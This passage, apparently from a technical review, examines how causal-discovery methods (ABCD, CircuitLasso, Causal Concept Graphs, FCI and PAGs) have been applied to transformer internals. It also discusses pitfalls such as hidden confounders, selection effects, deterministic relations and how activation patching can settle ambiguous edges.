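With all tests included, R was higher before legal moves at every length, though the difference was not significant at lengths 25 and 30. This is some evidence that conditional independences carry information that pairwise correlations lack. But the results at the four significant lengths are not independent, because they come from the same 1,000 games cut off at different points. Because of the mask, the attention rows of the first 15 moves also do not change as the game continues, so more than three quarters of the unconditional tests at length 17 are repeats from length 15.

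The share of legal moves rose with R in both Othello and chess. Rohekar and colleagues conclude that the networks generally fail to choose a legal move when confidence in the graph is low, but the trend doesn't establish that. Since 95 per cent of moves were legal overall, most could be legal even in low-scoring games.

The correlation also has an explanation that doesn't involve a causal model. An unusual position might be a common cause that both disturbs the attention matrix and leads the network to an illegal move. R may still be useful for predicting errors, and Rohekar and colleagues suggest applying it to hallucination in future work. To show that the graph helps, they would need to compare R with simpler signals, such as the probability the network assigns to its top-ranked move.

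### Switching off heads

The pruning experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the network. Rohekar and colleagues calculated R for each of the eight heads in the Othello network's last layer on each of the 1,000 games. They pooled the 8,000 scores and switched off the heads with the lowest 10 per cent of scores, then the lowest 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. They then repeated the experiment starting with the highest scores. The network made more legal moves when they removed low-scoring heads first than when they removed high-scoring heads first.

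This suggests that high-scoring heads matter more, but the pooling allows another explanation. Suppose the network would make an illegal move in 100 of the 1,000 games, and that all eight heads have low scores in those games. Switching off the heads with the lowest 10 per cent of scores removes every head from those 100 games, so accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Switching off those with the highest 10 per cent might remove every head from 100 games in which the network would have made a legal move. If 80 of those moves become illegal, accuracy falls to 82 per cent. The two curves would differ even if all eight heads were equally important within each game. Ranking the heads separately for each game would avoid this problem.

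Even with that correction, the experiment would test whole heads, not the edges in their graphs. A head might be important because it moves a lot of information, whether or not its PAG is right. To test an edge, a researcher could set a single attention weight to zero, or change one earlier move while keeping the sequence legal, and check whether the prediction responds as the graph implies.

### What else is known about these networks

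Li and colleagues had already tested whether the network represents the board, which is a different kind of world model. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. On the championship network, the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They then edited activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This experiment had a known correct answer and intervened directly on the representation.

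Rohekar and colleagues object that a board representation is specific to one game and leaves out the mechanism that generates the moves, whereas an SCM can describe any domain. That distinction is fair, but the board results also raise a problem for their method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The best probe on the championship network used activations from the fourth of eight layers. So by the last attention layer, much of the board is already available at the current position, and the network may need little information from the earlier moves that made its next move legal.

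Researchers also disagree about how good these board representations are. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the Othello probes with baselines that use facts such as when someone last played on a square but never simulate a flip. The evidence for a world model was strongest when the probes labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

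The championship network that Rohekar and colleagues used does badly on stricter tests. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that the network usually treats two openings differently even when they lead to the same board. When the experimenters replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it soon made illegal moves. A second network that Li and colleagues had trained on 20 million random games passed both tests. Comparing the two networks would therefore be a simple check on R. If R measures the quality of a world model, it should be higher for the second network.

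Chess models have similar weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested 24 of them and found that opponents playing only legal moves could get every one to make an illegal move. One model, trained on 500,000 games from the database that Toshniwal and colleagues used, made an illegal move in 82 per cent of its games against an opponent that played at random. In most of the 24 models, the board state that a probe could decode had little causal influence on the next move. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence for a world model of any kind, and a correlation between that rate and R is even weaker evidence.

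Other researchers have since compared attention with known causal graphs, though not with the PAG method. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examined TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on data from known SCMs. In the later layers, attention from the outcome to a feature reliably indicated that the feature was a direct cause. Relations among the features were spread across several heads, and no single head revealed them. If GPT-type models are similar, learning a separate graph for each head could miss most of the structure.

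Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained GPT-type transformers to forecast time series from known causal systems. They recovered the causal graphs well by measuring how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. Raw attention weights revealed little in deep models, though they worked much better in one-layer models. This raises doubts about ABCD, since both game-playing networks are deep, but doesn't directly refute it, because Wang and colleagues didn't test the covariance that ABCD computes. Hidden variables also led their method to report false causal links. Accuracy improved substantially when they used the transformer's graph as the starting point for a separate algorithm that allows for latent confounders.

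## Graphs over neurons and sparse features that leave hidden causes out

The graphs in the attention studies had tokens or moves as nodes. To learn how a network computes its output, researchers need nodes inside the network, such as neurons, attention heads or SAE features. Several groups have learned graphs over such units, or over the concepts the units are meant to represent, but none of the published graphs marks hidden common causes.

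In 2018, before SAEs were applied to language models, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg trained autoencoders on an image classifier's activations to extract concepts that people could recognise. They then built a Bayesian causal model over those concepts to find which ones influenced the classification.

A graph over neurons or sparse features shows causes reliably only if it includes every common cause of its nodes, a condition called causal sufficiency. *Position* (2026), which audits the assumptions behind causal claims about networks, lists "feature completeness" as a common assumption in SAE research. Feature completeness means that an SAE captures all causally relevant features, which amounts to causal sufficiency.

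### Regression in layer order

CircuitLasso, which Yin and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It regresses each activation on the activations that the network computes earlier, and draws an edge wherever a coefficient is not zero. With one row of X per unit and one column per prompt, it minimises

‖X − WᵀX‖² + λ‖W‖₁.

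Here W(i, j) is the weight of unit i in the regression for unit j. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second adds up the sizes of the weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

Methods that fit a graph in this way usually need an extra constraint to prevent cycles, and enforcing it takes most of the computation. The constraint is unnecessary for a transformer because the order of computation is known. Yin and colleagues fix W(i, j) at zero unless unit i comes before unit j, with attention before the feedforward block in each layer. This rules out cycles and splits the problem into separate regressions.

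CircuitLasso averages each activation over the prompt's tokens, so the amount of computation the regression needs doesn't depend on prompt length. That amount grows with the square of the number of places in the network where the researcher records activations.

### Accuracy on known circuits

Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, drawn as a graph. They tested 16 of the synthetic cases and one circuit from a real task, indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

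The competing methods were edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-ig, a more accurate version that averages gradients over several points.

| | EAP | EAP-ig | CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong edges per task, all 17 tasks | 3.61 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| Runtime per task | 33.7 s | 49.1 s | 16.3 s |
| False edges per synthetic case | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
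| Missed edges per synthetic case | 2.23 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Mean precision, synthetic cases | 0.514 | 0.852 | 0.705 |
| Mean recall, synthetic cases | 0.299 | 0.491 | 0.398 |

Yin and colleagues report that CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-ig and made about as many errors. A nonlinear version reduced the errors to 2.84 per task but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

The low error counts are less impressive given how small the circuits are. The 16 synthetic cases have only 53 true edges in total, so a method that always returned an empty graph would average 3.3 errors per case. CircuitLasso averaged 2.3, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. CircuitLasso found about 43 per cent of the true edges and EAP-ig about 50 per cent.

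Part of the gap in precision arises because the published table gives CircuitLasso zero precision in the three cases where it returned no edges. Across all 16 cases pooled together, about three quarters of the edges that CircuitLasso and EAP-ig reported were real, compared with 56 per cent for EAP.

Yin and colleagues don't report errors separately for the indirect-object task, but their averages imply roughly 16 wrong edges for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and 12 for EAP. EAP, the simplest patching method, therefore seems to have done best on the only real task in the comparison.

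These tests don't show how CircuitLasso handles hidden causes, because every component of the true circuit was among the recorded variables. The prompts may still have introduced a common cause. Patching methods compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one, and CircuitLasso's dataset mixed the two. Two components that respond to the corruption will therefore correlate even if neither affects the other. The regression corrects for this only to the extent that earlier activations reflect whether the prompt was clean or corrupted.

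### Two false edges from one hidden cause

The running example from the section on FCI (B = A + L + noise and D = C + L + noise, with L hidden) shows what a regression does when a cause is missing. Suppose D is a feature in a later layer than A, B and C. L could be an unrecorded feature in an early layer that influences B and also reaches D through the residual stream.

Regressing D on the three recorded features gives

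D ≈ −0.5 A + 0.5 B + 1.0 C.

Only the weight of C is right. Neither A nor B influences D, so switching off either would leave D unchanged. A and B get false weights because B − A equals L plus noise, which makes it the best available substitute for L. The regression uses B for its information about L and subtracts A to remove the part of B unrelated to L. More data would not help, because the weights converge to exactly these values. For the same data, FCI returns A o→ B ↔ D ←o C. This graph has no edge between A and D, and its edge between B and D correctly rules out an effect of either on the other.

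Yin and colleagues write that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold "only approximately" in a transformer, and that they do not rely on theorems that require them. The residual stream carries earlier contributions past the recorded units, and an SAE doesn't fully reconstruct the activations. Because a network's activations are deterministic, Yin and colleagues interpret the residual term as the error of a linear approximation rather than as noise. They describe the result as a "dependency skeleton", a sparse summary of which components influence which others, and warn against reading its weights as exact causal effects.

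They consider this skeleton a conservative map because the penalty removes weak dependences, whether these come from omitted causes or from small real effects. But a hidden cause can also produce a strong dependence. The table shows the weights in the running example as the penalty increases. The predictors are scaled to equal variance, as in CircuitLasso, and the weights are then converted back to the original units. The penalty is added to half the mean squared error.

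| Penalty λ | Weight of A (true effect 0) | Weight of B (true effect 0) | Weight of C (true effect 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.26 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

A penalty between 0.58 and 1 removes both false edges and keeps the real one. This works only because C has a strong effect. If its effect were 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would remove the edge from C but leave the false edge from B, so no penalty could give the right graph. The lasso separates strong dependences from weak ones, whether they come from effects or from confounding.

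Yin and colleagues also point out that a real dependence will almost always have a nonzero regression weight, which is a reason to trust missing edges. Trusting the edges that are present would require the converse, that a nonzero weight implies a real dependence, and hidden causes make that false.

### Circuits of SAE features

CircuitLasso's main advantage is scale. Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using SAEs with 32,768 features per layer. They used 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable English or not. They regressed the features of each layer on those of the layer before, and the label on the features of the last layer. They then traced important features backwards through the layers and named them based on the words that activated them.

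Some concepts persist from layer to layer. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" appears in every layer from 8 to 12. Other concepts merge or become narrower. A feature in layer 11 responds only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also responds to other "-self" words.

One edge runs from a feature for eating in layer 8 to a feature for hunger in layer 9. Yin and colleagues call this apparently anti-causal, because people get hungry before they eat. That objection is about people. The edge could still describe the network correctly, since it is quite plausible that GPT-2 uses mentions of food to compute its hunger feature.

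Another edge they call spurious connects a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, probably because the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. In one of their examples, "He said that himself was hungry", GPT-2's attention mask rules out this influence, since nothing computed at "hungry" can reach the earlier word "himself". CircuitLasso cannot account for this because it averages over tokens, and the layer order alone permits the edge. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps token positions and considers effects only on later layers at the same or a later token.

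Yin and colleagues attribute the spurious edge to bias in the training data and suggest using such edges to find and correct biases in the model. But the 8,551 CoLA sentences alone could have produced the correlation. The edge would then reflect the linguists' choice of examples, not a bias that editing GPT-2 could correct.

The last step of the circuit is also weak. The layer-12 features correctly predicted the acceptability of 72.77 per cent of test sentences with the best penalty, and still 69.14 per cent with a penalty that suppressed nearly all the weights. The features in the circuit therefore account for only a small part of what makes a sentence acceptable.

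Yin and colleagues ran two ablation tests on their circuit. In the first, they removed features from GPT-2 itself, and the circuit did about as well as one from SHIFT, a method based on interventions. This is evidence that the selected features matter. In the second, which they present as new, they removed single edges by setting regression weights to zero. This changes the regression's output but leaves GPT-2 unchanged, so it cannot show whether an edge such as the one from hunger to "-self" exists in the network.

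Yin and colleagues got better results on a practical task, predicting people's professions from short biographies after training on data in which profession and gender were strongly correlated. They used the lasso to select features at a single layer, removed those related to gender by hand, and retrained the classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model they tested, this reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on balanced data after 125 seconds of computation, compared with 96.0 per cent after 1,056 seconds for SHIFT with retraining. This shows that the lasso selects features quickly, but the procedure uses no edges between features, so a hidden common cause of two features could not mislead it in the same way.

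### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, also fitted a linear model to SAE features, but they took all their features from one layer. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They averaged the layer 12 residual stream over each question's tokens and trained an SAE on these averages, with 256 features of which exactly 13 are active at a time. They then learned a graph for each benchmark over its 64 most frequently active features. The three graphs have 226, 260 and 234 arrows.

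Using a single layer creates a basic problem, because the SAE computes all 64 features side by side from the same vector and none of them can influence another during a forward pass. Their correlations must come from earlier computation, from the prompts, or from the SAE, whose limit of 13 active features forces some to be off when others are on. If we ignore that limit, a correct graph with hidden causes would have only bidirected edges. Meherab and colleagues instead have at least 226 arrows, each of which represents an effect of one feature on another. They mention the single layer as a limitation, saying that reasoning probably spans several layers, but using one layer also rules out the effects that these arrows represent.

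The method has no layer order to use, so it has to find the directions itself. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for cycles. Meherab and colleagues attribute this penalty to DAGMA, but the published formula is from an earlier method, NOTEARS. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5 and variances of 1 and 4. An arrow towards the feature with the larger variance leaves a total error of 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, while the opposite arrow leaves 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.75. The method will therefore draw the arrow towards the feature with the larger variance, unless the small penalty on weights changes the result. Multiplying the other feature's values by 10 would reverse the arrow without any change to the network.

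This weakness is well known. Yin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showing that such methods can succeed on simulated data just by sorting variables by variance. CircuitLasso avoids the problem by taking the order of the variables from the network.

To test their graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduce a Causal Fidelity Score. It compares 20 features with many outgoing arrows to 20 chosen at random, and averages the ratio of their effects. Their method scored 5.65 on average. A baseline that ranks features by variance scored 3.38, one that ranks them by activation size scored 2.48, and random choice scored 1.03.

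Meherab and colleagues compute the "effects" in this score from the fitted equations, not from GPT-2. They set feature i to zero in those equations and calculate how the predictions for its downstream neighbours change. For neighbour j, the change is the feature's activation times the weight W(i, j). The score therefore uses the graph's own weights to compare features that have many arrows with random features, and it would be high even if every arrow came from confounding.

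Random features without outgoing arrows raise the score further. They have no effect by definition, so the ratio reaches its upper limit of 10, which Meherab and colleagues say happened often. If 9 of the 20 random features had no outgoing arrows and the other ratios were all 2, the score would be 5.6. Meherab and colleagues regard the reported score as a lower bound because of the limit, but they also recommend drawing the random features only from those with at least one arrow.

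They also connect each graph's shape to the kind of reasoning involved. The LogiQA graph is the most chain-like, which they consider consistent with step-by-step deduction. But their histogram of prompt lengths shows LogiQA prompts with close to zero words, because that dataset keeps its context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received the same prompts, the graph cannot reflect deductions from the missing context.

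*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) learns the features and their graph together, and allows a feature to have several parents, where earlier structured SAEs allowed only one. It also warns that recovering the right features does not guarantee recovering the right relations between them.

### Concepts and counterfactual chains

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, describe their graphs as models of an LLM's inference, but the nodes are concepts that the LLM identifies in a text. As with the annotated birds, none of them is an activation. The method has four steps:

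1. The LLM classifies each text, for example by diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a patient's description.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as fever or light sensitivity, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. Each rewritten text becomes the starting point for the next, which gives a chain of counterfactuals, 11 rounds long.
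4. A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG learns a graph over the concepts and the prediction from the expanded dataset.

In step 3, the method accepts a rewritten text only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. If a rewrite fails, the LLM gets up to five more attempts.

σ-CG comes closest to a PAG learner among the methods in this section. Forré and Mooij designed it in 2018 for systems with cycles and latent confounders. But Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues chose it because it handles cycles and discrete variables, and they describe its output as an ordinary directed graph.

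They tested three LLMs on disease diagnosis, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers to a question. There is no correct graph to compare with, so they checked whether the parents of the prediction in the learned graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The table gives the accuracy using the parents, then the average accuracy using sets that lack at least one parent.

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choosing an answer |
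|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

The parents did better than the average in every case, by 2 to 8 percentage points. But this is a test of prediction, and a confounded concept can predict as well as a cause. In the running example, A and B improve the prediction of D although they have no effect on it. The comparison also favours large parent sets. If all five concepts are parents, every alternative set contains fewer concepts.

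Hidden common causes are hard to avoid here because every label depends on the same text. A single phrase may lead the LLM to label both fever and fatigue as signs of influenza. Its overall assessment of the case may do the same, since each label records which diagnoses the concept supports. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues include the text in their formal graph and assume that it affects the prediction only through the concepts. But an independence test can't hold the text fixed and still compare different labels, so in practice the text acts as an unrecorded common cause.

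The counterfactual texts could have provided better evidence. If the LLM removes light sensitivity from a description and the diagnosis changes from migraine to sinusitis, that is an experimental result. But σ-CG receives the rewritten texts as one pooled dataset, with no record of which concept each rewrite targeted.

The acceptance rule may also remove informative cases. If changing one concept really does change four others in the LLM's view, the rule would reject every such rewrite, and the strongest effects would be missing from the data. Selecting texts by how many concepts changed also conditions on a common effect, which can make otherwise unconnected concepts dependent. Comparing the diagnosis before and after every proposed rewrite, including the rejected ones, would avoid both problems.

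### Allowing for hidden causes among internal units

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run FCI, ICD or another PAG-learning algorithm on a language model's hidden states, attention heads or SAE features. The graphs produced by the methods in this section therefore cannot yet be compared with a PAG of the same units.

A less drastic change would be to add hidden causes to the regression. *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders* (Yu and Honorio, 2026) does this for linear models with a small number of hidden variables. The method splits the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, into a sparse part that comes from the relations among the recorded variables and a low-rank part that comes from the hidden ones. An entry in the precision matrix is zero if two variables are uncorrelated given all the others.

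| Pair | Entry in the precision matrix | Sparse part | Low-rank part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B and D | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| C and D | −0.67 | −1 | 0.33 |

The sparse part has no entry for A and D or for B and D, so a graph based on it would contain neither false edge. Finding the split from data generally takes many more than four variables, and works best when each hidden cause affects many of them. The residual stream may well produce such causes. Getting enough data is difficult, because Yu and Honorio's guarantee requires a sample that grows in proportion to the number of recorded variables times the number of hidden ones. For one hidden cause and the 32,768 features of a GPT-2 layer, that product is almost four times the number of CoLA sentences.

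A PAG learner would face a different obstacle, because it would find few independences among the features. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, every feature has some effect on every feature in a later layer at the same or a later token, and the vast majority of these effects are weak. With enough data, FCI's independence tests would detect nearly all of them, and it would draw an o→ edge from almost every earlier feature to every later one. Such an edge leaves open whether the earlier feature is a cause. To get an informative graph, an analyst would have to treat dependences below some threshold as zero, and the edge marks would depend on the threshold.

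*InterpBench* would be a good place to try this, because its circuits are known. A researcher could leave one component out of the recorded activations, derive the correct ancestral graph for the others, and check whether the algorithm returns a bidirected edge where the missing component had two effects. Running CircuitLasso on the same data would show how many false edges the omission causes. However, of the 16 circuits that Yin and colleagues used, 12 have only two or three edges, so removing a component would often leave almost nothing to learn. Each model also implements a single algorithm, whereas the features of a real language model serve many tasks at once and probably share many more causes.

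## Hidden causes, determinism and interventions inside a network

A researcher can record every activation in a network, which nobody can do with the causes of a disease. FCI can't handle a graph of all those activations, however, so the researcher has to choose which to include. A graph that contained all of them and the input tokens would include every common cause inside the network, and a PAG would seem unnecessary. But it would also leave independence tests without the variation they need, because the network computes each activation exactly from earlier ones. That variation comes from whatever the graph leaves out, as do the hidden causes.

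### What can still be hidden

The simplest hidden cause is a component that the researcher could have recorded but left out, such as an attention head or one of the thousands of SAE features outside the graph. Adding it to the graph makes it an observed variable.

The topic of the prompt is harder to deal with because it affects many features at once. Suppose the topic gives ten features a correlation of 0.5 with one another, although none influences another. The partial correlation between two of them given k of the others is 0.5/(1 + 0.5k), which is still 0.1 when k = 8. With 10,000 prompts, z is about 10, so FCI keeps all 45 edges. This leaves no colliders to orient, and every mark stays a circle, as may have happened with the bird annotations. Bidirected edges would appear only if the graph also contained causes unrelated to the topic that each affect a single feature, like A and C in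 the running example. A researcher who has topic labels could instead use prompts on a single topic.

SAE reconstruction error is another hidden cause. Later layers compute their activations from the full vector h, but the graph contains only the features that make up the approximation ĥ. If the SAE has no feature for sarcasm, and two features in a later layer depend on sarcasm, nothing in the graph accounts for their correlation. Unlike most hidden causes, this error is easy to compute, since it is h − ĥ. A researcher could add it to the graph as a single vector-valued variable, but the independence tests would then have to handle vectors.

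The causes of the text itself lie outside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example from probing, where word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained to detect one may be detecting the other. That correlation comes from the language. In a graph of the network's computation, it acts like a topic and reaches the activations only through the tokens. ABCD aims instead for a graph of how the text came about, where the hidden causes of interest are the writer's reasons, which no activation records.

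A network may well have a feature for the topic, but it computes that feature from the words, so conditioning on the feature can't fully replace conditioning on the topic. For example, let ten words each equal the topic plus independent noise with the same variance as the topic, and let the feature be their average. Any two words have a correlation of 0.5 and are independent given the topic, but their partial correlation given the feature is −0.11 because the feature is their common effect. This error shrinks as the number of words grows.

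### What layer order adds

Suppose feature X is in layer 2, Y in layer 5 and Z in layer 9, and the only independence is between X and Z given Y. Without the layer order, this is the chain with five explanations, X o–o Y o–o Z. A later feature can't influence an earlier one, so each edge gets an arrowhead at its later end:

X o→ Y o→ Z.

Y is not a collider, so the circle at Y must be a tail:

X o→ Y → Z.

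Only two explanations remain, X → Y → Z and X ↔ Y → Z. The circle at X means we do not know whether X influences Y or the two merely share a hidden cause.

Layer order can also prove a hidden cause exists. If the independence tests put an arrowhead at the earlier end of an edge, as in X ←o Y, layer order adds one at the later end, and the edge becomes X ↔ Y.

The best-known theorem about this kind of knowledge doesn't quite apply to layers. Andrews, Spirtes and Cooper (2020), in *On the Completeness of Causal Discovery in the Presence of Latent Confounding*, prove that FCI stays sound and complete when the variables fall into tiers with a known causal order. Complete means that FCI finds every mark that the independences and the order together determine. But their definition of tiered knowledge requires that whenever an edge joins variables from different tiers, the earlier variable is a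 cause of the later one, which excludes X ↔ Y across tiers. They give a corresponding case for time series, where tiered knowledge no longer applies because a hidden variable at one time step influences a hidden variable at the next.

Such cases are common in a transformer, since a hidden feature in layer 2 can affect recorded features in layers 5 and 9 through the residual stream. Treating layers as tiers in this strict sense would change the circle at X to a tail, marking X as a cause of Y without evidence. The layer order only justifies assuming that later features don't cause earlier ones.

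*Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) covers this weaker kind. Its algorithm adds known marks to a PAG one at a time and applies an extended set of orientation rules after each. In a four-variable example, knowing that one variable doesn't cause another reduces the equivalence class from 35 MAGs to 13 and settles marks on two other edges. The paper proves that the rules find every implied mark in some settings. It has no proof for the general case, but its simulations produced no counterexample. A circle that remains after adding layer order therefore probably reflects a real ambiguity.

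### Keeping only the correct answers

Both papers assume no selection, and selection can make even the arrowhead inferred from layer order wrong. Suppose feature A is in layer 3 and feature B is in layer 7. Each is active on half of the prompts, independently of the other, and the model answers correctly whenever at least one is active. To study how the model succeeds, a researcher keeps only the prompts with correct answers.

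Three combinations remain, all equally common: A alone, B alone, and both. A is now active on half of the prompts with B and on all of the prompts without B, so their correlation is −0.5. Both features influence which prompts stay in the sample, so the correct MAG is A — B, with a tail at each end. The researcher knows that B can't influence A and may want to add an arrowhead at B. But where selection is possible, an arrowhead at B also means that B doesn't influence selection, and B does influence it here. Changing the edge to A o→ B would wrongly suggest that A affects B or that the two share a hidden cause.

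The researcher can easily avoid this mistake by keeping all the prompts and adding the correctness of each answer as a variable. Correctness comes last in the computation, and FCI can identify it as a common effect of A and B.

### When nothing is left to vary

Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to follow from the graph, but exact computation creates independences that don't. Suppose layer 3 writes a value X to the residual stream, and no block changes that part of the stream before layer 8. If a researcher records the same direction at layer 8 as Y, then Y = X. A feature Z in layer 9 depends on Y, so the graph is X → Y → Z.

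Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z and Y is a deterministic function of X. X and Z are independent given Y, as the graph implies, but Y and Z are also independent given X, because fixing X makes Y constant. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses this structure to show how the PC algorithm fails. PC deletes both X–Z and Y–Z, which leaves Z with no edges, although it depends strongly on both X and Y. FCI begins with the same tests and makes the same mistake. If Y is an exact copy of X, the formula for the partial correlation of Y and Z given X is zero divided by zero, so the software will either stop or return a number that depends on rounding.

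Later blocks often change the copy slightly. Suppose X has variance 1, Y is X plus a small independent disturbance, and Z = 0.6Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.64. The table shows how many prompts the test needs for a 50% chance of keeping the edge between Y and Z at the 0.05 level.

| Standard deviation of the disturbance | Partial correlation of Y and Z given X | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
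| 0.1 | 0.075 | About 700 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | About 68,000 |
| 0 | Undefined | No number is enough |

Since prompts are cheap, a near copy is often only a matter of sample size.

Copies are only one kind of deterministic relation. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one variable is the sum of two others, V3 = V1 + V2. V3 influences a fourth variable, but conditioning on V1 and V2 leaves V3 constant, so a conditional independence test would delete the edge between V3 and the fourth variable. Every transformer layer contains a similar sum, because the residual stream after the layer is the stream before it plus the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks. In an SAE with exactly 13 active features, the on/off states of the other features determine the state of any one feature.

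A conditioning set can also mislead without fixing either tested variable. Suppose X determines Y, and Y influences two later features, Z1 and Z2. Of X and Y, only Y separates Z1 and Z2 in the graph, but they are also independent given X in the data because fixing X fixes Y. Li and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that these are the only two sources of extra independences in the data.

### What the repairs cover

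Li and colleagues' repair is to score whole graphs instead of testing pairs. The score rewards fit and penalises edges, and an exact search finds the graph with the best score. With enough data, this gives the right equivalence class if the true class is the *only* sparsest one whose implied independences all hold. That condition is weaker than faithfulness. Exact search is slow, so their algorithm, DGES, uses it only where necessary:

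1. It detects clusters of variables with a deterministic relation among them.
2. It runs a faster greedy search over all the variables. If an apparent independence arises only because the conditioning set determines one of the pair, it ignores that independence and keeps the edge.
3. It runs the exact search on the clusters and their neighbours to remove unnecessary edges.

DGES assumes that there are no hidden confounders, so it gives up the main advantage of a PAG. It also can't determine the graph when Y is a residual-stream copy of X. X → Y → Z fits the data with two edges, but so does Y ← X → Z, where Z depends on the original instead of the copy, so the true equivalence class is not the only sparsest one. No method can tell these two graphs apart from observations alone, since X and Y never differ. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing Y at layer 8 and leaving X as it was.

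In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) allow both hidden confounders and deterministic relations in the same model. They believe theirs is the first identifiability result to do so. They treat each recorded variable as a linear mixture of independent sources. A source that directly enters two variables acts as a hidden confounder. If the sources are non-Gaussian, statistical methods can estimate how much each source contributes to each variable. Their method then uses the pattern of shared sources to work out which variables cause which.

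This requires every variable to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. A sum of two variables can meet this requirement because each may contribute sources the other lacks, but a copy can't because it has exactly the same sources as the original. A feedforward block has a similar problem, since it computes its output from the stream at a single token and adds no new source. Its computation is also nonlinear, so the model doesn't cover it anyway.

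The practical way to handle a copy is to merge it with its original into one variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) considers a more general form of merging, in which each node of the graph is a vector. Deterministic relations among a vector's entries can violate faithfulness among those entries while faithfulness still holds among the vectors. Merging would therefore help with deterministic relations among the features of one SAE, but not when one vector in the graph is an exact function of another.

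The published PAG studies mostly avoid determinism. Sani and colleagues assume that no annotated feature is an exact function of another. In the GPT studies, the correlations come from a triangular attention matrix with positive weights on the diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so no token is an exact linear function of the others. A study of SAE features or residual-stream directions would have to handle deterministic relations among its variables.

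### Turning a circle into a tail

Activation patching can determine whether the circle in X o→ Y → Z should be a tail. The researcher patches X and measures the change in Y rather than in the output. If Y changes, X is an ancestor of Y, so the circle becomes a tail and the graph is X → Y → Z.

The same experiment can check the missing edge between X and Z. According to the graph, X affects Z only through Y, so Z should stay the same if the researcher patches X but holds Y at its original value. If Z changes, the independence test was wrong.

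Finding edge marks takes fewer patches than drawing a full circuit diagram. A mark depends on whether X influences Y by any route, so patching X once and recording all later features tests every circle at X. For two layers of 10,000 features each, this takes 10,000 patches per prompt instead of the 100 million needed to test each edge separately.

After adding a tail, the researcher should rerun the orientation rules, because one mark can imply others, though the standard rules may not find them all. Andrews and colleagues give a four-variable example in which knowing that C causes D logically implies that B causes A, but FCI leaves the circle at B. Venkateswaran and Perković prove that the extended rules are complete in certain settings, including when outside knowledge settles every circle on the o→ edges of the original PAG. A full set of patching experiments could provide that knowledge.

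A tail doesn't rule out confounding, but comparing the patching result with the observed association can reveal it. In the modified medical experiment, the two would differ by 0.24, the part of the association that comes from the hidden cause.

Like the independence tests, patching needs a threshold, because the many weak effects between features would otherwise turn nearly every circle into a tail. A tail then means an effect at least as large as the threshold.

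### When patching shows no effect

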